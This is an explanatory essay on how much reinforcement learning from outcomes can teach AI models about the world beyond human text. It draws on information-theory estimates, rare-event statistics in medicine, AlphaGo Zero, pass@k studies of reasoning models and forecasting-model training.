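When the event happens, training most strongly reinforces the reasoning behind the 40% forecast, the worst of the four. When it doesn't happen, training most strongly reinforces the reasoning behind the 5% forecast. The correct forecast scores best only on average, and by a small margin. Subtracting the group's average removes the effect of anything that raises or lowers all four scores together, such as an especially hard question, but not the effect of luck in the outcome.

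The method works anyway because, as Morris and colleagues explain, only the useful features of an answer tend to go with a high reward. The useful changes add up and the rest cancel, but this takes many samples.

### Bits per outcome

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated how much a model could learn from reinforcement learning (RL) and from training on text. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking out one token from the roughly 100,000 that a model uses takes about 16 bits. A well-trained model can already predict most of what it reads, so Ord estimates that each token gives it about 3 bits of new information. A page of 600 tokens would then offer about 1,800 bits.

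A yes-or-no outcome offers at most one:

H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p)

Learning whether an event happened gives, on average, 1 bit of information when the event has an even chance, 0.47 bits when it has a 10% chance and 0.02 bits when it has a 0.2% chance. To get at most one bit, a model may have to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, or perhaps a million for a long software task. Ord concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousandth and a millionth as much information as an hour of pretraining.

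*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, applies similar arithmetic to actual training runs. In one of the company's own experiments, a model answered about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, trained on 5.3 million answers and so received about 5.3 million bits, roughly as much as a dozen novels provide by Ord's estimate.

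Reinforcement learning nevertheless works very well. Morris and colleagues tested how small a change it needs. They froze a model with 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 added numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Across six sets of mathematics problems, this gave about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights. On school-level word problems, the model reached 91% when the 13 numbers were trained by reinforcement learning, but only 83% when they were trained by imitating worked solutions. Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so nearly all of the ability must have been in the model already. Morris and colleagues also note that this family of models may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

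*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post, argues that reinforcement learning works despite providing few bits because every bit of reward is about success at the task. Pretraining provides far more bits, but most concern details irrelevant to the task, such as the wording of a sentence. A few hundred steps of reinforcement learning can therefore greatly improve a model's performance, provided that pretraining has made the model good enough to succeed sometimes. The post accepts that reward could not teach a model language from scratch.

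Ord also warns that his figures are only upper limits and that some bits are worth far more than others. He guesses that scarce information limits a model's breadth more than its depth. DeepMind's early game-playing agents became superhuman at single Atari games, but training on one game usually interfered with learning another. If he is right, that counts against the scale claim, which is that learning from more outcomes gives a better general picture of the world. Ord separately gives a pessimistic estimate of how fast reinforcement learning improves with more computing power, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the data behind that estimate are thin.

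### Rare events

A few bits can be enough to correct an important mistake. For example, one bit is enough to record whether the blood pressure drug lengthens or shortens life. But observing whether a single patient dies or survives provides much less than one bit of information about that.

Suppose the consensus puts some risk at 5% and the truth is 10%. Each death makes the 10% figure twice as likely relative to the 5% figure, because 0.10/0.05 = 2. Each survival multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The average gain per patient, in logarithms, is

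0.1 ln(0.10/0.05) + 0.9 ln(0.90/0.95) ≈ 0.0207

Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total gain of ln 20 ≈ 3.00, which takes about 145 patients. If the consensus is 0.1% and the truth is 0.2%, the average gain per patient is 0.00039, and the same strength of evidence takes about 7,700 patients. In both cases, there are roughly fifteen deaths where the consensus predicted seven or eight.

Even these numbers are optimistic:

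- They are averages. After 145 patients, there is still a 13% chance that the evidence favors the wrong figure.
- A model that began 100 to 1 in favor of the doctors' figure would still favor it by 5 to 1 after seeing evidence of 20 to 1 against it.
- The risk doubles in both examples. If the drug raises two-year deaths from 2.0% to 2.2%, it takes about 30,000 treated patients to detect the harm, even if everyone knows the 2.0% exactly.

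This is a problem for the hypothesis because outcomes are scarcest for rare events, where human models of the world are most likely to fail. People see common events often enough to notice when they are wrong about them. Turtel and colleagues trained their model on 5,120 questions, fewer than it takes to tell a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%. They also limit forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so their model cannot forecast a risk below 0.1%.

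It also weakens the argument that a few bits of reward are enough because all of them are relevant. In mathematics, a correct answer passes the check every time. But when the true risk is 10%, one patient's outcome carries 0.47 bits, of which only about 0.03 help distinguish a 10% risk from a 5% risk, and the rest reflect chance.

A model can pool evidence from different subjects. If people underestimate rare dangers in general, 7,700 outcomes from medicine, engineering and finance could reveal the tendency, and the model could raise all its small probabilities. This would improve its average score but worsen the estimates that people had right. To learn which dangers people underestimate, the model would need enough outcomes for each kind of danger, or some other knowledge that links them.

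Text has an advantage here because one sentence can summarize thousands of outcomes. Once researchers have followed 7,700 patients and counted the deaths, a model can learn the result from a few dozen tokens, provided it treats the report as reliable. Learning directly from outcomes can add the most where nobody has counted them.

### Late, missing and misleading outcomes

Two-year survival takes two years to observe, and by then the company may well have replaced the model. Turtel and colleagues avoid the wait by using events that have already happened and showing the model only news from before a chosen date. The events must also come after the model's pretraining text ends, or the model might remember them. That leaves a short window, and their questions all concern events days or weeks ahead. A second language model reads later reports to decide what happened, so these outcomes still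 reach the forecaster through human text. This hardly matters for an election result, but it might for a cause of death, because doctors who trust a drug are unlikely to name it on a death certificate.

Some trials are too expensive or harmful to run, and others can't be repeated. For example, nobody can start a nuclear war to find out how it would go.

Forecasters have another advantage over agents that act. A model can make four forecasts about one election and learn from all of them, because the forecasts don't change the result. But when it advises a patient, it can observe only the result of the advice the patient follows. A model that starts out imitating doctors well will also rarely give unusual advice. If it recommends stopping a blood pressure drug once in a thousand answers, a million patients have to consult it before it can observe a thousand who stopped. *How Can LLM RL Work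 Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* points out that reinforcement learning on language models hardly explores yet, because it relies on pretraining to supply the behavior worth reinforcing. The actions that would expose an error humans share are therefore among those a model trained on human text is least likely to try.

The same outcomes can also fit several explanations. When frail patients stop taking a drug, "the drug prolongs life" and "robust people live longer" may predict exactly the same hospital records. If they do, each patient's record adds, on average, no evidence for one explanation over the other, so no number of records can distinguish them.

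Finally, the world changes. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton and Javed describe the big world hypothesis, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's model can therefore only be a rough approximation. It is fitted to the part of the world the agent is in at the moment, so the agent has to keep learning as it meets other parts. *The World Is Bigger!* develops a computationally-embedded version of the hypothesis, in which an agent of any capacity is constrained because it is part of its environment.

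Sutton sees the hypothesis as a reason to prefer experience to a finite stock of text. But the hypothesis also limits what can be learned from experience, because old outcomes go out of date. A clinic that treats 1,000 patients a year needs nearly eight years to collect 7,700 outcomes. If by then its patients are older or take a new medicine alongside the drug, the early cases no longer reflect the current risk.

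### Getting more from experience

Sutton's proposed agent learns its world model by predicting everything it senses, so it is unfair to compare one bit of reward with a page of text. These observations can be as dense as text. If patients' temperatures vary with a standard deviation of 0.7 degrees, a reading to the nearest tenth of a degree carries nearly five bits, and a hospital takes many readings a day. Suppose the blood pressure drug damages the kidneys long before it kills anyone. A model that predicts laboratory results could find the damage in far fewer patients than it would need if it only counted deaths. But if the harm comes through something the hospital doesn't measure, more temperature readings won't reveal it.

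Agents can also practise in learned simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model trained to predict how an agent's next action will change its environment. An agent can practise against these predictions, or one model can learn both to predict and to act. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), different world models may represent different parts of the world, depending on what is useful for prediction and decisions. But a learned simulator, like a simulated patient built from a textbook, can't reveal a harm that was missing from its training data.

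Simulators and artificial data are limited by how well their designers understand the problem. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, as a bat does. To generate training data for it, engineers would first need experts who understood the problem, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

Choosing the right experiment can reduce the number of patients needed the most. If the drug doubles everyone's risk of death, a trial with frail patients, whose risk rises from 5% to 10%, needs about 145 of them. A trial with healthy patients, whose risk rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, needs 7,700. An agent that picks the frail patients learns the same thing from about a fiftieth as many people, but exposes them to more danger. It must also already suspect the drug to choose this trial. Trying a random alternative on a small share of all patients requires no suspicion, but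 it again needs a very large number of patients.

### The theorem that general agents contain world models

Silver and Sutton expect that agents will learn how the world works as they learn to act well. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a result of this kind. Their environment has a finite number of states, and P<sub>ss′</sub>(a) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. The agent sees the whole state, the probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. The agent receives goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state, taking a certain action there and then reaching another. The largest number of steps in any goal is the depth, n.

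The agent doesn't have to be perfect. On every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe which actions the agent chooses for different goals can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer estimates the unknown probability that an action causes a side effect by giving the agent a choice between two goals. One is for the side effect to occur at most k times in a series of attempts, and the other is for it to occur more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one goal, and a capable agent picks the more likely one. The observer raises k until the agent switches goals, which shows roughly how many side effects to expect. Dividing that by the number of attempts gives the approximate probability.

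The bound is loose for rare events. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, it allows an error of about 4.5 percentage points for a 10% probability. For a probability of 0.2%, it allows an error of about 0.7 points, so the agent could treat the side effect as impossible or as about four times as common as it is. To lower that limit to 0.1 points, the agent would have to succeed at goals about 4,400 steps deep. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect agent need not learn rare transitions.

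They also tested the idea on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition. Even so, the recovered probabilities were accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents mastered deeper goals.

A second theorem shows that when an agent aims only at the next state, even optimal choices put no limits on the environment's probabilities. An adviser that aims only to lower blood pressure by the next visit could therefore choose perfectly without a world model of this kind. The paper also notes that an agent can be optimal for every goal without knowing which of two simultaneous changes causes the other. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that the best policy for a single reward contains information equal to the number of states times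 the logarithm of the number of actions. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, which is enough to name the best action in each state but far too little to specify the environment's 1,900 independent probabilities.

The assumptions exclude much of medicine, because no action leads back from death and a doctor never sees a patient's whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided that δ is below one half. But the goals in this version refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes adds that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

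Richens and colleagues conclude that any training method that produces a general agent also gives it a world model. They do not claim that the agent uses this model to plan. Their theorem applies to any agent that meets the standard of competence, whatever it learned from. A language model trained entirely on human text would contain an accurate world model if it could reach deep enough goals. An agent that could not reach such goals might lack one, even after years of training on real outcomes.

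## Experiments with exact checking: games, mathematics and code

The rules of a board game determine who won, so an AI can play millions of games and get a correct outcome for each. Proofs and code are almost as convenient, because a computer can check a proof line by line or run code against tests. Outcomes are rarely late or missing, and an AI can generate as many as its computing power allows. If learning from outcomes didn't beat imitation under these conditions, it probably wouldn't in medicine, which lacks most of these advantages. For the same reason, success under these conditions is weaker evidence about medicine than failure would be.

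### Go with and without human games

Early versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo began by training on thousands of games between people, but its successor AlphaGo Zero used none (Google DeepMind, 2017). In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues ran the cleanest available comparison of the two methods by training two networks with the same architecture. One learned from amateur games on the KGS server, while the other, AlphaGo Zero's, started with random moves and learned only from games against itself.

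Each network looks at a position and outputs a probability p<sub>a</sub> for every move a, along with a forecast v of who will win, from −1 to 1. Both networks learned by reducing essentially the same loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ<sub>a</sub> π<sub>a</sub> log p<sub>a</sub> + c‖θ‖²

Here z is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise, and the last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is the cross-entropy, as in imitation. For the human-trained network, π gave a probability of 1 to the move the person played. For AlphaGo Zero, π came from a search that looked ahead 1,600 times before each move, using the network to decide which lines to explore, and was based on how often the search had explored each move. The search usually chose better moves than the network did alone, so the network improved by learning to copy it. The program then played new games using the network and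 search together, and training on the results corrected the network's forecasts of who would win.

After AlphaGo Zero had trained for three days on 4.9 million games, the human-trained network was still better at predicting professional players' moves. It predicted 54.3% of them correctly, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. But AlphaGo Zero played much better. Within 24 hours of starting training, it beat a similar player built on the human-trained network.

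The networks' forecasts of who would win those professional games bear more directly on world models. Silver and colleagues rescaled the error to a Brier score, where lower is better and always answering 50% gets 0.25. The human-trained network scored 0.207 and AlphaGo Zero 0.177. (One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but its table of errors is clear.) AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, yet it forecast the results of human games better than a network trained on them. Part of the gap may come from the set-up. The human-trained network learned from amateurs' games, and Silver and colleagues gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of the usual weight in its loss, because a network can easily memorize who won a limited set of games, whereas AlphaGo Zero could always play more.

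Matches against earlier programs give a better idea of AlphaGo Zero's strength. After 72 hours of training, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training had started from human games. Starting from human play evidently gave Master no lasting advantage, and may have held it back. But Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board, so this match isolates the effect of human games less well than the test between the two networks.

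AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, but in an unusual order. Beginners learn early about ladders, a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. It also found standard corner sequences that professionals play and later favored previously unknown variations, which is about as close as Go comes to correcting a shared human error. After 47 hours, for example, it played one popular corner sequence most often, but it later switched to a new variation of it.

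People can learn some of this knowledge too. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by self-play. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from its network and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. The sample was small, and the test used only positions chosen to illustrate the concepts, so the study doesn't show that the grandmasters won more games. It does suggest that AlphaZero's network contained chess knowledge that the best human players lacked but could learn to use. *Transcendence* offers no evidence of such knowledge in its chess models, which imitated human games.

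### A mistake that self-play missed

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It won by steering the game into positions where KataGo made serious blunders, not by playing Go well. Human experts could learn this method and consistently beat superhuman programs without a computer's help.

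A likely explanation is that self-play produces outcomes only for the positions it reaches. A strong program rarely makes the odd moves that lead to the positions it misjudges, so it seldom discovers its mistakes. The rules of Go give the right result for every position, and KataGo could in principle have played any of them, but those results can't correct its judgement of positions it doesn't reach. Similarly, a treatment adviser that hardly ever recommends stopping the blood pressure drug will seldom learn what happens when patients stop taking it.

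The attack also worked, unchanged, against other superhuman Go programs. So programs trained on outcomes can share an error, probably because they learn in similar ways, much as doctors can share one because they read the same textbooks. Comparing the programs would not have revealed the mistake, since they agreed.

Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack, which added the outcomes missing from earlier training, and found that the core weakness persisted. This is some evidence against the idea that more experience will fill in the gaps. KataGo's world model was good enough to beat any person who played normally, but it still had a flaw that people could understand and exploit.

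Self-play still produced a far better Go player than imitation did. But average strength is a poor guide to how a system will behave in unusual situations, particularly when someone is looking for its mistakes.

### From games to language models

AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves because every game of Go ends with a winner. A language model that wrote random characters would practically never produce a valid proof, so it would have nothing to learn from. Outcome training in mathematics and code therefore starts from human work. According to Silver and Sutton, DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a proof checker. They describe it as the first program to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof counts don't show how much the human and generated proofs each contributed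 to its success.

The "Zero" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero means that the company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model, one fresh from pretraining, without first showing it worked examples. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text, some of it mathematics. Many researchers believed that such reinforcement learning taught models new ways of reasoning, such as checking their own work. Others suspected that the base model could already do these things and that reward only made it do them more often.

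### Pass@k

The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k. A model attempts a problem k times and passes if at least one attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, its chance of passing is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of 92%. A high pass@1 shows that a model is reliable. A high pass@256 shows that the solution is somewhere within its reach. Suppose that training makes a model much better at one problem and makes it give up on another:

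| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good on the usual test, but it can solve only half as many problems.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt or a few at each problem, but the base models caught up and passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about nine percentage points more of the problems than its trained version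 when both had 128 attempts.

A model with hundreds of attempts might just guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that the models had solved. The base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had written at least one correct chain of reasoning. Guessing is also unlikely to explain success in programming, where an answer must pass every test. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as practised then, did not extend models' abilities beyond those gained in pretraining. Copying solutions from a stronger model did expand what a model could solve, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the hypothesis.

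Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, studied a model with a billion weights at 13 points during its reinforcement learning on arithmetic. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual name for training with a verifier.) They planted mistakes in the model's solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from its internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every point, so the model did not seem to develop a clearer internal sign of an error. But there wasn't much improvement to explain, since first-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 rose by only three problems out of 128.

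### Why pass@256 can fall while a model learns

Later work weakens Yue and colleagues' conclusion without disputing their measurements. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out that a typical training run makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of solving the problem on each attempt is probably around 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256. It can only make the model favor the solutions it already finds over rarer ones that it might need elsewhere.

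In their own training run, average pass@1 on two difficult test sets rose from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable, but a larger number became unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

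A problem labelled "unsolvable" may be one that the base model solves only rarely. If it solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the apparently new abilities may be old ones that the first test missed. The gains from the training method Chen and colleagues propose are also uneven. With 256 attempts per problem, their method solved 63.3% of the AIME 2025 competition problems and the base model solved 53.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. On their other three test sets, the method did no more than match the base model, to within half a percentage point.

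With the standard method, a model learns nothing from problems it always fails, which are where it most needs to learn. If all its answers fail, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, added a little imitation to get round this. They picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve, trained it on a teacher's worked solutions, and then returned to reinforcement learning. After three such rounds, pass@256 averaged 9.8 percentage points above the base models' across five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, so the models needed the worked solutions to go beyond their starting point.

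### New abilities from old skills

Researchers cannot tell exactly what data a commercial model was pretrained on, so they cannot be sure that an ability is new. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial word problems. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. An answer counted only if every intermediate step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

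On problems of the length covered in pretraining, reinforcement learning improved pass@1 and left pass@128 unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On longer problems, the result depended on how hard the practice problems were. Practice on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 even on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model almost always failed. The largest gain was 42 percentage points. Practice on problems that were much too easy or too hard was much less effective.

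They also tested whether skills carry over from one setting to another, such as from a story about animals in a zoo to one about teachers in a school. When the new setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skills to it. When simple examples from the new setting made up just 1% of pretraining, reinforcement learning taught the model to solve even the longest problems there.

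*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a similar limit in programming. It trained a model with four billion weights to write simulations of bouncing objects. After training, the model could combine features it had practised only separately, such as by simulating a box that both rotates and moves. It passed every test on 60–70% of these problems, up from near zero before training. On kinds of motion that required a new idea, such as perfectly repeating paths, it stayed near zero.

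A model that has each separate skill may still be unable to learn to combine them through reinforcement learning. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, trained three small models on artificial tasks that required combining skills. Some could perform every step reliably but gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. Adding a modest number of worked examples of combining the skills fixed this, and reinforcement learning then led to large gains. Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can already do.

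The two sides can disagree about the same training because gains on each step multiply over a long problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and a model gets each right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves the long problem 12% of the time, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. Training has only made each step more reliable, yet the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on parts a model can already solve lets it construct lines of reasoning that were absent before.

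A formal result supports the opposite view. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that these methods can make no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, so in practice the limit is what it can find with the available computing power, and that limit moves as the model improves. I would call the results on longer problems new abilities, though they are new combinations of parts that came from pretraining.

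Some evidence also suggests that reinforcement learning generalizes better than imitation. According to Qu's summary, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) found in controlled tasks that fine-tuning on examples helped teach the form of an answer but was prone to memorization, while training on outcomes carried over better to new cases. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found a similar result with questions that require linking several facts. Imitating complete solutions worked better on combinations like those in training, while reinforcement learning on top of basic skills worked better on unfamiliar ones. Some of this advantage may come from the variety of attempts the model writes during reinforcement learning, rather than from the outcomes themselves, because a fixed set of examples may be too uniform. If so, more varied examples would close some of the gap.

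### Mathematics in 2026

These experiments used small models, and the strongest systems have since gone much further. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a fairly well-known geometry problem, in May 2026. Williams also reports that in September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

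In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had tried roughly 4,000 problems, and most results took about three hours of computing on average, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It evidently failed on most of the problems, but this was acceptable because the results took so little computing. Mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion", according to Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026).

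On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can differ from a standard estimate. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, which all accepted it. No readable version exists. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

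These results refute any strong form of the ceiling claim that covers systems with a proof checker, but Sutton's version exempts such systems. It is also hard to say how much of the success comes from outcome training, because the models had read a great deal of human mathematics and had a long time to work on each problem, and Claude worked with a mathematician. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes steering the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might combine, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end.

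Reinforcement learning probably contributed a lot. Even Yue and colleagues, who doubt that it adds abilities, call it the key driver of the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1. To measure its contribution, someone would have to test the model from before reinforcement learning on the same problems, with the same checker and the same amount of computing power. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published such a comparison for these results.

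A checker is also useful outside training. If a model finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts, a mathematician can run it 10,000 times and use the checker to find the correct proof. A doctor can't try 10,000 treatments on a patient in the same way. Because wrong proofs use up only computing power, pass@k matters more for research than pass@1, and training that raises pass@1 but lowers pass@256 could make a model worse at finding difficult proofs.

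The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also did not correct a shared human error, since mathematicians had correctly assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. Most people were wrong about how soon AI would prove it. Expert forecasters had put the chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year at 10%. Humans may have been able to prove the hypothesis without AI, as mathematicians are still examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without it.

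### Calculating consequences and learning about the world

Williams raises the possibility that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model that could solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

In games, much of a system's strength can come from calculation. Without search, the network of the larger AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 3,055, close to that of the program that beat the European champion in 2015. With search, the rating was 5,185. At that gap, the network alone should win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The search needs no information about Go beyond the rules, which Silver and colleagues supplied. AlphaGo Zero had to learn which positions are promising, but not how a move changes the board.

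Sutton draws the same distinction in his interview with Patel, where he says that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from building a model of the physical world, whose behavior an agent has to learn. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from the axioms because the axioms contain everything relevant. Doctors could not write down axioms today that imply the blood pressure drug shortens lives, so someone has to give it to patients and see how long they live.

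## Experiments with world events: training models on forecasts that have resolved

The winner of an election can't be deduced from axioms, so forecasting world events has more in common with medicine than with mathematics. It also gives researchers a precise record of what people believed beforehand, which medical records rarely provide. People post probabilities for future events on the website Metaculus. On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents means traders collectively give it about a 30% chance. Once the outcome is known, researchers can directly compare the forecasts of a model trained on outcomes with those of the human crowd.

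### One training run, step by step

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues used dated news articles to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, to forecast events. For each training example, they set a cutoff date, and an automated process wrote a yes-or-no question about something that later news should settle, such as a court's decision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash determined the answers from later news, and Turtel and colleagues discarded any question it could not settle with high confidence. Qwen3-32B read each question with some articles from before the cutoff and made four forecasts. Training reinforced the reasoning behind those with above-average log scores.

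The model went through 5,120 questions in 160 batches of 32, so it saw each question once. The training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025. The test forecasts began in February 2025 and covered 500 more questions made in the same way, plus 293 that people had written for Metaculus. These are the results on the Metaculus questions, where calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened:

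| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 |
| Qwen3-32B before training, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.104 |

Training on a few thousand outcomes helped more than a sevenfold increase in model size. But before training, the model's Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% to every question. Its log score was −0.721, worse than the −0.693 for a constant 50%, because its forecasts were far too confident.

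Much of the improvement could have come from better calibration alone. Suppose someone sorted the untrained model's forecasts into ten groups by probability and shifted each group by its average error. If events that the model called 80% likely happened 60% of the time, those forecasts would all drop by 20 points. This would lower the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least the square of the average gap, or 0.218² ≈ 0.047. The total improvement was 0.068, so about 70% of it was available without learning anything new about the world. That share is slightly too high because the correction uses the outcomes of the test questions. But the trained model still had calibration errors, so its ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones may have improved more than the remaining 30% suggests.

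Turtel and colleagues don't report a score for the people who forecast the same Metaculus questions, so their results can't show whether the model corrected any human mistakes.

### Finding evidence and judging it

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, measured directly where the gain comes from. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, to search a news archive and forecast the same event on several dates, and they scored every forecast against the outcome. Their Brier score sums the squared errors over all possible answers, so it runs from 0 to 2 and isn't comparable with the scores above. Training lowered the score from 0.731 to 0.626.

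They then saved the articles the model had found before and after training and had several models forecast from each set without searching further. Every model scored better with the articles found after training, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored better by 0.058 to 0.060. So training made the model a little better at finding evidence and much better at turning it into a probability. The trained model still led by 0.035, over half as much, when neither had any articles to read.

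Some of that advantage may be knowledge of how such questions usually turn out. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would happen by a certain date. On Mantic's scale, a constant 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, only 18.8% of comparable questions had resolved "yes", and answering 18.8% to every question in the test scored 22.3. The model scored 38.6 before training and 45.8 afterwards, slightly ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Knowing how rarely such questions resolve "yes" was therefore enough to get about half the trained model's score, and that rate depends on which questions people choose to write as well as on what happens in the world.

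Mantic gathered research on each question before training began and put it in the prompt. Without this research and some specialized forecasting tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. That fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the trained model extracts more from the text it is given. It also shows the limits of better judgement, since training can't recover a fact that isn't in the prompt.

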